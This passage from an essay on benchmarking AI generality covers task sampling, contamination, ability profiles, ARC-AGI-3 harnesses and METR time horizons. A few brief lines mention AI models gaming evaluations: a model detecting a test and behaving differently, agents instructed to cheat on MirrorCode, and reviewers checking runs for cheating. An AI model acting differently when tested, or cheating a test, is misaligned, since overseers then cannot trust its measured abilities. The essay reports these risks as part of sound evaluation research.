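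His figure of 300 agrees with the rule of three. Lee estimates that a single human baseline for a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more, so baselines for 300 such tasks would cost at least $2.4 million. Human grading is unlikely to meet the noise requirement at any price, because two of GDPval's experts agree only about 71% of the time.

### Proving that a car is safe

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. At the time, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse than human drivers, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human death rate. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average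 of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the best case, since it assumes no deaths. If the cars killed people 20% less often than human drivers do, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference, which would take about 500 years. If the cars were only 5% better, it would take nearly 10,000 years. Less serious outcomes are much easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury, or two months of driving, would be enough to show that the cars match that rate.

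Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove the cars were safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended adding simulations, tests of particular scenarios and pilot studies, along with regulations that could change as evidence came in. They still expected some uncertainty to remain.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has done something similar. Before releasing a version of its software, it prepares a safety case, a formal argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. After release, it counts crashes. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 instead of an expected 58.

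That distance is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. At the death rate they used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over it, too few for a useful comparison. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo has not yet driven far enough to analyse fatal crashes separately. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) drew statistical conclusions about serious injuries after only 56.7 million miles, partly because the difference between Waymo and human drivers was large.

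An outside study's results broadly match Waymo's. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the advantage ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin the cars crashed slightly more often than people did. The Austin result may have been chance, since the sample was small and Waymo's own later count shows 84% fewer injury crashes there. Still, the overall 68% was based mostly on data from other cities, which limited what it could show about Austin.

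Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to such totals on other grounds. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), he argues that they can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases, minor incidents and embarrassing traffic jams. He has a point about unusual cases, because a good average is weak evidence about any particular rare situation. Waymo acknowledges that the cities in its comparison get no appreciable snow, so even a very large number of miles in Phoenix would provide very little evidence about driving in a blizzard.

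The companies and regulators let the cars onto the roads based on partial evidence, without waiting for proof about deaths, and learned the rest from use. This has worked well so far, at least in places like those where the cars already drive.

### How tasks get into a suite

A taxi has to deal with whatever is on the street, and its customers decide where it goes, so its miles are a fairly natural sample of the driving in its area. The people who build an AI benchmark instead choose its tasks themselves, usually because they can grade them.

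Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes traditional benchmark tasks as text-only, easy to grade, and short enough for an expert to finish in several hours. Lee contrasts such tasks with ordinary work, where one job depends on another, goals change, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result was good.

A larger sample does not correct this kind of bias. Suppose half of all tasks are easy to grade, and a system succeeds at 98% of those and 60% of the others. Its true success rate is 79%. A suite of only easily graded tasks will give an estimate of about 98%. Adding another ten thousand of them will make the estimate more precise, but it will still be about 98%.

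The choice of tasks can also bias scores downward. Kwa says METR tries to make tasks slightly too hard for the models it expects, because a test that every model passes cannot show which is more capable. A low score on such a suite may therefore understate how much ordinary work a system can do.

A tester could avoid these choices by drawing 300 O*NET statements at random. At GDPval's rates, the professionals' work and the grading would cost about $340,000 for the first model, which is affordable. But the sample would soon include a duty that nobody can grade in an afternoon, such as managing a department, and a tester who replaced it with something easier would be choosing tasks again.

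Developers may also unintentionally train a model on test questions and answers that are on the internet, which is called contamination. If a system passes 300 tasks but has seen the answers to 100 of them, only the other 200 are evidence, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1% to 1.5%. The tester seldom knows how many answers the system has seen. A search for copied text will not find every case, because two programs can do the same thing with different code. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, study models that reproduce the logic of a program from their training data in ways that such a search misses.

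Keeping the items private prevents leaks, but developers can still train on similar tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This method suits any task that a computer can grade, including many benchmark tasks. The model does get better at the tasks it trains on, so this isn't cheating, but its score becomes a poor guide to tasks for which nobody has built a training exercise.

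A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, so its score supports a conclusion about ordinary use only if we assume that it behaves the same way in both settings.

### Two benchmarks and how long they lasted

GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, shows how careful construction can keep a benchmark useful. At the end of 2023, its makers hired experts to write the questions and to try one another's, so that physicists, for example, could confirm that the chemistry questions were hard for outsiders. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did not yet exist in their present form. When OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, some mathematics benchmarks saturated at once, while scores on GPQA jumped but left room for improvement. Burnham's date for GPQA's saturation implies that it stayed useful for about two years, which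 he called impressive on the Epoch AI podcast.

Two years is long for a modern benchmark, but shorter than many of the projects an executive is expected to complete. GPQA's size also becomes a limitation near the top of the scale. With 198 questions, a score of 95% has a margin of error of about three points, so it would be hard to tell whether a model scoring 96% is better than one scoring 94%.

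Adamczewski designed MirrorCode so that he could increase its difficulty almost without limit, and its programs range from tiny utilities to software with around a hundred thousand lines of code. The AI has to recreate each program from its documentation, some example tests and a copy that it can run but not read. It has no internet access. To prevent the AI from just storing the right answers, Epoch AI withholds 34% of the tests on average and scores the new program on a separate system that doesn't contain the original. Epoch also explicitly told agents to cheat, and none succeeded against the current version.

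Even so, many of the tasks Adamczewski created early in the project were saturated before he could publish them. In April 2026, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that would take people weeks. Epoch launched the benchmark in June (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). By then, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had rebuilt gotree in 14 hours for $251. Epoch estimates that an engineer without AI would have needed 2 to 17 weeks.

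The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks at launch, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%. All the models tested could reliably rebuild the small programs, but none could rebuild the largest. Their failed attempts typically still passed at least 90% of the tests. Readers could therefore describe the same models as nearly perfect or as failing about half the time, depending on whether they count tests or whole programs. Epoch's current leaderboard omits the small programs. This is sensible for comparing models, but it makes the remaining tasks even less representative of programming in general.

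Contamination may explain some of the success, since the original programs are open-source and models have probably seen their code. Epoch screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some they apparently had memorised. It concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results but may have contributed to them. That seems fair, and it is hard to conclude much more when the code has been public for years.

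Burnham argues that a benchmark saturated on release is not a failure, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. He adds that developers can reduce the risk of wasted effort by publishing a few hard tasks before they build the rest. This is reasonable for tracking progress. But if the aim is to validate a claim of general competence, a saturated benchmark shows only that models can do the tasks in it, and the difficult part of the population of tasks remains untested.

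### How far to generalise

The disagreement between Burnham and Adamczewski over GDPval extends to benchmarks in general. Burnham takes a high score to show that the system can do tasks like those in the benchmark, unless the developer has trained on the answers. A model that does well on GPQA can answer self-contained science questions at graduate level, but GPQA was not designed to test whether the model would speed up a working chemist. He thinks that people who are disappointed by benchmarks have usually inferred too much from them.

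Adamczewski accepts part of this and admits that he was naive about GPQA. But he thinks there is a persistent gap between benchmarks and reality. If someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer such questions, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy and society than he saw when models were scoring about 50%. Designers keep trying to build benchmarks that capture some broad ability, and models do well on them but turn out to be less useful in practice than expected. He suspects that long, complicated work is inherently hard to turn into a benchmark.

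The GPQA example is weaker than it looks. An assistant that gets half its answers wrong is of limited use to anyone who can't check them, and businesses take time to adopt even a good one. GPQA could therefore have measured exactly what it was supposed to, even if the economic effects at that stage were modest. Repeated disappointment is more troubling than this one example, because benchmarks that were merely imprecise would sometimes underestimate how useful systems turn out to be. We would expect repeated disappointment if suites contain too many tasks that are easy to specify and grade.

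Burnham's counterexample is the Winograd schema, a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that readers can resolve only with some knowledge of the world. He recalls that success on these sentences was once on a list of signs that AGI had arrived. Models mastered them and nothing dramatic happened overnight, but he thinks the result correctly indicated that computers were learning to use language flexibly, which turned out to be very important. Adamczewski replies that AI would not have had much impact if it had stopped improving then. Both could be right, since success on a test can be real progress towards AGI without showing that AGI is close.

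Much of the dispute is about what the word "like" covers. Burnham's rule is safe as long as people apply it to very similar tasks, but Adamczewski points out that nobody can say exactly where similarity ends. Hardly any employer needs answers to GPQA questions, so an employer who uses the score has to generalise at least a little. The rule of three applies only to the population of tasks from which the sample came.

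Burnham suggests keeping two unrelated benchmarks secret, perhaps one of routine office work and one of new video games, and checking whether scores on both rise together. He concedes that a developer might happen to have trained on something similar to one of them, and Adamczewski doubts that skill at a new game is good evidence of ability to do a temp's job. But if the scores did rise together, and training on similar tasks could not explain it, results on a few tasks would be evidence about many untested ones.

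## Testing underlying abilities instead of tasks

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have unrelated content. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is likely to be better than average at continuing a number series or picturing how a shape looks from behind. The English psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904, and later researchers have found it in nearly every varied set of mental tests. Nobody tests a school-leaver on every duty in O*NET, because an hour or two of testing can forecast, imperfectly, how the person will do at many tasks the tests leave out.

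If AI systems were like people in this respect, premise 2 would be doubtful, because a tester would need only good measurements of the few abilities that most tasks draw on, rather than a large sample of tasks.

### The general factor

Suppose several hundred people take four tests, and their scores have the correlations below. A correlation is 1 if two sets of scores rise together perfectly and 0 if they show no tendency to rise or fall together.

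| | Vocabulary | Number series | Shape rotation | Word recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Number series | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Shape rotation | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Word recall | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Psychologists use factor analysis to see whether one hidden quantity, or factor, could explain the whole table. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. If the factor is all that the tests have in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. Let v, n and s be the loadings of vocabulary, number series and shape rotation. Then

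v × n = 0.56, v × s = 0.48 and n × s = 0.42.

Therefore v² = (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64, which gives v = 0.8, n = 0.7 and s = 0.6. Three tests will usually yield some solution, so word recall provides the check on the single-factor model. Its correlation of 0.40 with vocabulary implies a loading of 0.5, which predicts correlations of 0.35 with number series and 0.30 with shape rotation, and both match the table. Real data never fit this neatly, so researchers use software to find the loadings that fit best, and they add factors where similar tests correlate more strongly than a single factor can explain.

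Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variation that the factor accounts for. Here that share is 64% for vocabulary and 25% for word recall, with an average of about 44%. Psychologists call a factor shared by all the tests in a battery the general factor, or g.

The calculation does not show that the mind contains a single general ability. Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that the same correlations would appear if people had many small, independent abilities and each test drew on many of them. Which account is right hardly matters for forecasting.

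A much more important limitation here is that factor analysis finds only abilities that vary between the people tested. Nearly every adult can remember in the afternoon what a colleague said in the morning, so testing this would not help distinguish between job applicants, and a test battery for them can leave it out. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* that hiring relies on such shared abilities, which nobody can assume an AI system has.

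### A total out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, try to test the foundation as well. By their definition, an AGI is at least as versatile and proficient at mental tasks as a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up from about a century of factor analyses. The theory arranges human abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow ones such as spatial scanning at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad domains, each worth 10 points:

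| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A score of 100 would mean AGI. The individual tests are often easy for people. One general knowledge question is whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. For memory storage, a system must, for example, recall the gist of a film or keep applying a user's correction without a reminder. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the kinds of task but supply no fixed set of questions, so anyone can check a system by hand, and memorising an answer key would help little.

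Hendrycks and colleagues chose the equal weights to reward breadth rather than deriving them from factor analysis, so speed, including reaction time, counts for as much as reasoning. They say the total concerns human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and does not directly predict automation. Even a score of 100 would therefore be only indirect evidence that a system met the definition in OpenAI's charter.

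### What an average hides

A system that scored 5.7 in every domain would have the same total as GPT-5, 57. The two would be very different to work with, because GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories.

One remedy is to replace the ordinary, arithmetic mean with the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product. Suppose a later version of GPT-5 scores 1% on memory storage and the same as before on everything else, so that its scores are 90%, 100%, 100%, 70%, 40%, 1%, 40%, 40%, 60% and 30%. The arithmetic mean is 57.1% and the geometric mean is 38.6%. A system that scored 57.1% in every domain would get 57.1% either way, so the gap of more than 18 points indicates uneven scores. If memory storage then improves from 1% to 40%, the arithmetic mean rises by only four points, to 61%, while the geometric mean rises by 17, to 56%.

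With the actual score of 0 for memory storage, the geometric mean is 0 for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, which hides all the progress between them. It is also very sensitive to small differences near zero, because a rise from 1% to 2% counts as a doubling of ability. Doubling the percentage of test questions answered correctly may not mean that ability has doubled.

Prunty and colleagues use a geometric mean to estimate how well a system suits a workplace activity, and they treat this choice as an assumption about the work. In some jobs, a strength can compensate for a weakness. For example, an agent with no lasting memory can keep good notes about invoices. In others, the weakest ability limits performance. Their example is driving, where excellent spatial reasoning doesn't help someone who has never learned to operate the controls. No single average can be right for both kinds of job, which is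 a good reason to publish the separate scores.

### A profile in place of a total

In DeepMind's framework, Burnell and colleagues give a system a separate percentile, with its uncertainty, for each of the ten faculties. They want each task to isolate one faculty, and each faculty to have several tasks in different formats, because the format alone can raise or lower a score. They also want the test items kept private and an outside party to audit both the tasks and the results.

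Few such tests existed when Burnell and colleagues published the framework in March 2026. DeepMind therefore announced a contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, with $200,000 in prizes. Entrants had about a month to submit entries for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), attention, executive functions and social cognition.

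One prize for executive functions went to Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by its co-designer zxsimon, describes a game in which the player either gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them. Partway through, the goal changes. A small Claude model had put five days into a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, concluded that it must finish what it had started, and kept building. In another game, a Qwen model found the best match-up on its third turn and then spent about ten turns confirming that the alternatives were worse.

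These are failures of planning and flexibility that would be serious in a manager. The five people who tried the games found them trivial. That sample is enough to show that people can play the games but too small to rank a system by percentile against humans, so the entry covers only part of what Burnell and colleagues proposed. zxsimon also acknowledges that little evidence connects such tests with real work by language models, whereas psychologists have spent decades linking human test scores to professional success.

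In November 2026, DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark with a different purpose. It has 544 prompts (Kelly, 2026, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). Models have to answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. The benchmark tests for occasional errors on easy questions, which an ability profile can miss because a system may make them even if it is well above the median at reasoning.

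### Learning something new

The researcher François Chollet took another approach with ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks now run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation defines AGI as a system that could learn anything a person can, just as efficiently. Its tests therefore use puzzles that are meant to be unfamiliar to everyone and to require very little knowledge.

In the first two versions, the system sees a few examples of a visual pattern, works out the rule and applies it to a new case. People with no training can solve every task in ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), but the best entry in the 2025 contest scored only 24%. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%. It also mentions a model trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. This model almost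 certainly could not draft a contract or plan a delivery route. A person who solved a third of these puzzles would presumably have many other abilities, but the small model's score is no reason to expect any from it.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. An agent has to explore, work out how the game behaves, infer the goal and plan its moves. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it. This standard is slightly demanding because it excludes players who gave up.

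When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1%, The Decoder reported. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own features. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra with the adapter needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize says it had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI.

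The foundation had also said at launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this after Astra's result. Its reasons are that the games, unlike most of life, have a narrow format, fixed goals and rules that involve no chance. It set this condition before any model came close, so it was not moving the goalposts in response to Astra. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

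### The same model, 37 points apart

Astra's two scores differ by 37 points, although the model is the same. With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations when they approach the limit of what the model can process at once. OpenAI had raised the issue in July, when an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got low scores although it had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the tripling to the same two features.

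The harness affects both Astra's top score and how much extra thinking appears to help it. Across all reasoning effort settings, which limit how much the model thinks, Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. At the "low" setting, it scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter.

ARC Prize defends both harnesses. The standard one gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its maker designed for it. It also seems closer to the conditions under which people played, since they could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. But the standard interface is useful for comparing companies. With that interface, Faisal puts Claude Fable 5.2 ahead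 at 81.2%, compared with 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores 100% with its adapter.

In a third set-up, Astra could write and run code. For a maze game, it wrote a route-finding program and then added separate programs for combat and for moving guards. The foundation attributes these results to the model and its tools together, because the human players had no such tools.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They accept that this is awkward, a little like saying that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Including tools can also change which ability a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a history quiz, its score reflects its skill at searching rather than its memory. Forecasts based on ability scores are therefore safest for work done in the same harness as the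 test.

### Do abilities rise together in machines?

In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 made almost no progress in games that untrained people could finish, yet its work on GDPval usually matched or beat a professional's. No known person has this combination of abilities. The harness may explain part of the gap, but Astra was uneven in the opposite direction, mastering the games and failing at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, calls this unevenness "jagged intelligence", according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). His example was that models good enough to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad still made mistakes in elementary mathematics.

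A general factor can exist despite odd cases, because correlations allow exceptions. Ryan Burnell and three colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) explained the results better than one. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did find a general factor across 591 models and 12 tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). Models with more parameters tended to score higher on it.

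The general factor is less impressive because of its relation with model size. In a primary school, shoe size correlates with reading, spelling and long division, because older children have bigger feet and know more. A factor analysis of all four would find a strong general factor that mostly reflected age. Larger and newer language models are likewise better at nearly everything, so a sample that mixes small and large models will show strong correlations. An employer choosing between two leading models needs to know whether the one that is better at puzzles is also better at accounting, and a correlation driven mainly by size is little help. Many public models are also adaptations of the same few originals, so the 591 models provide fewer than 591 independent cases.

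Prunty and colleagues use item-response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of whoever answers it on one scale. In its simplest form,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty))).

A system whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a system one unit above it has a 73% chance. Prunty and colleagues use a version that gives each system several abilities and each question several demands. They collected 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks and had two language models rate how much each question demanded of 18 capabilities. The models' ratings did not agree for prospective memory (remembering to do something later) or for attention with inhibitory control, so the researchers dropped both. They merged the other 16 into eight because questions that demand one capability tend to demand others.

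They then profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI. All six had similar profiles, strongest in knowledge, language and social cognition and weakest in planning, reasoning about actions and keeping track of objects. The better systems' main advantages were in planning and combining information, with little difference in knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro was far ahead of the rest at planning. If one general factor explained all these differences, the abilities would be more likely to rise together.

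These findings are useful but rather fragile. The average success rate was similar on questions that required knowledge (59.0%) and questions that required planning (57.3%), so the large difference between those abilities comes from the statistical model, which has to separate demands that occur together in nearly every question. Prunty and colleagues also say that equal levels of demand on two capabilities are not necessarily equal in absolute terms, which makes it hard to say that a system is worse at one than at the other. Gemini 3 Flash was both a rater and one of the six systems tested, although Prunty and colleagues argue that rating a question is separate from answering it. Six systems are too few to establish a factor structure, and none of them is as capable as Astra.

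### When the same score means different things

Even if human and machine scores had similar correlations, a tester would still have to show measurement invariance. A test is invariant between two groups if members with the same ability have the same chance of getting any score, whichever group they belong to. Without invariance, a human and a machine could get the same score but differ in ability.

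Suppose that a reasoning test has been calibrated on people, with the average adult's ability set at 0 and one standard deviation at 1, and that for people

expected score = 20 + 6 × ability.

A person who scores 38 has an estimated ability of 3, better than about 99.9% of adults. Now suppose that an AI system's training data included many similar questions, which raises its scores by 15 points whatever its ability:

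expected score = 35 + 6 × ability.

For this system, a score of 38 corresponds to an ability of only 0.5, which about 31% of adults exceed. Anyone who interprets the score with the human formula will mistake a fairly ordinary reasoner for an exceptional one.

The slope can differ as well as the starting point. If the system can look up every answer, it might score 40 at any level of ability, in which case the test would not measure its reasoning. Psychologists usually check for invariance in stages. They check whether the same tests group together under the same factors in both populations, then whether the loadings match, and then whether the starting points match. They can safely compare the average abilities of the two groups only if all three hold.

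Prunty and colleagues warn that human tests are short and that models have probably seen them, or close copies, in training. A model may pass a test of understanding other people's beliefs by recognising the pattern of the question, and then fail in an unfamiliar situation. Hassabis's example is also a reason to doubt invariance, which implies that questions that are easy for people should be easy for a system of similar ability.

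It is unclear which population of AI systems a tester should study. A psychologist can sample adults and expect next year's adults to be much like this year's. AI models come from a few companies that change their methods every few months, so a factor structure found in the models of 2024 may not describe those of 2026. This weakens the objection to premise 2. A short battery forecasts a person's performance well because researchers have observed many other people doing both the tests and the work. Researchers have few such observations of AI systems, and those they have soon go out of date.

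### Ability profiles and running a company

Prunty and colleagues also asked 410 employees what their work requires. Each chose the five most important activities in their job and, for each activity, divided 100 points among the five capabilities it needed most. Planning, knowledge, working memory, language and procedural memory (knowing how to do things) received the most weight in nearly every activity. Planning is also one of the weakest abilities in the AI profiles, which is a plausible reason for caution about using AI for executive tasks. But the employees worked in six areas, including warehousing, programming, administration and client care, and none of the six was senior management. The researchers describe their suitability scores as a way to choose what to try out, much as an aptitude test shortlists candidates who must still complete a probationary period.

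Burnell and colleagues call cognitive benchmarking "not a substitute for applied, end-to-end evaluations". They expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long, multi-step tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle in complicated dealings with people. Either weakness would seriously handicap a chief executive. They add that researchers have yet to demonstrate these relationships between abilities and task performance.

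A low score on an ability is probably more informative than a high one. If a system keeps building a useless farm after noticing the mistake, it should not run a factory unless a better harness corrects the problem. A system that abandons the farm at the right moment has shown only that it can do so in a game of about twenty turns with a clear winning strategy, whereas a chief executive who cancels a half-built factory may never learn whether that was right. To find out how well success at such games predicts success in running a company, researchers would need the ability profiles of many systems and the results of the companies those systems had run, which take years to arrive.

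## Measuring systems by the length of task they complete

A system could match people at every kind of work but only on short tasks. It might produce a sales forecast, which takes a person an afternoon, but be unable to turn round a failing factory, which takes years. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo built task length into the definition of AGI. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-second AGI would have to beat them at recognising objects, answering trivia questions and knowing what happens if someone pushes a string. A one-minute AGI would also have to beat them at answering questions about short passages of text. According to *What is the t-AGI framework?*, an online FAQ, much longer tasks include founding a startup and supervising large projects, and a one-year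 AGI would beat people at basically everything.

The time t is measured from when the expert begins the task, so it leaves out the years of training. A chess grandmaster may need only a second to see that a position is lost, but few people could learn to do that in a month. Tasks of the same length can also differ greatly in difficulty for a machine. Summarising ten thousand pages of letters and persuading two family firms to merge might each take a person several weeks, but present systems are far better at the first. To show that a system was a one-week AGI, a tester would need a suite covering most cognitive tasks of that length, and would again face all the problems of testing for breadth.

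### How METR measures a time horizon

METR also measures systems by task length, but on a much narrower range of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines a system's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each of them. METR first hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks. About four people attempt a typical task, generally with the same instructions as the system. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours and a fourth gives up, the length is two hours. When METR has no reliable times for a task, often because too few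 people succeed, it uses an expert's estimate instead. It does so for 29% of the tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

The system then attempts each task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

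p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success at a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

This is the item-response formula with the logarithm of the time humans take in place of a question's difficulty, so it assumes that each doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data for 26 systems by letting the increase vary with task length. The assumption holds fairly well overall, but tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look identical on METR's chart.

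### From sixteen hours to a year

Suppose a system has a horizon of 16 hours. Its chances at longer tasks are easiest to calculate with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are 1 at the horizon, and each doubling of task length multiplies them by e^(−β). With each doubling, the odds halve if β is 0.69 and fall by 30% if β is 0.36.

A working week of 40 hours is 2.5 times the horizon, or 1.32 doublings. With the steeper slope, the odds are 0.5^1.32 = 0.4, so the chance of success is 0.4/1.4, or 29%. The other figures follow in the same way:

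| Task | Human working time | Doublings beyond 16 hours | Success if odds halve | Success if odds fall by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week | 40 hours | 1.32 | 29% | 38% |
| A month | 160 hours | 3.32 | 9% | 23% |
| A year | 2,000 hours | 6.97 | 0.8% | 7.7% |

Two testers could agree on the horizon but differ by a factor of almost ten in their estimates of success on year-long tasks, because they assume different slopes for how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. Both slopes are plausible. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies that its odds of success fell by about 43% each time task length doubled. Testing more tasks of an hour or two would help to establish the slope up to 16 hours, but could not show whether it stays the same up to a year.

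### Results, and the ceiling of the suite

In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. On the new suite, the doubling time was 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, compared with 165 and 109 days on the old one.

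Part of this apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks. With the new suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, though neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The update also raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31.

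The shortage of long tasks soon made estimates imprecise. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it takes about 16 months to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top. Lee explains that it was difficult to put an upper limit on Opus 4.6's ability because it was solving some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

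In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says that in January she expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Seven weeks later, the best estimate was already 12 hours. She doesn't take that figure literally, although she works at METR. She still thought it showed that her forecast was too low.

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its suite. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responded to the excitement that followed by arguing that 50% success is a low bar and that the suite still had plenty of room to separate models at 80% or 95%. He is right that models take longer to reach the 16-hour limit under a stricter standard, since Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success was only about four hours. But if the trend continued, models would reach the limit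 at 80% too within a year or so, and measuring a 99% horizon would require far more tasks.

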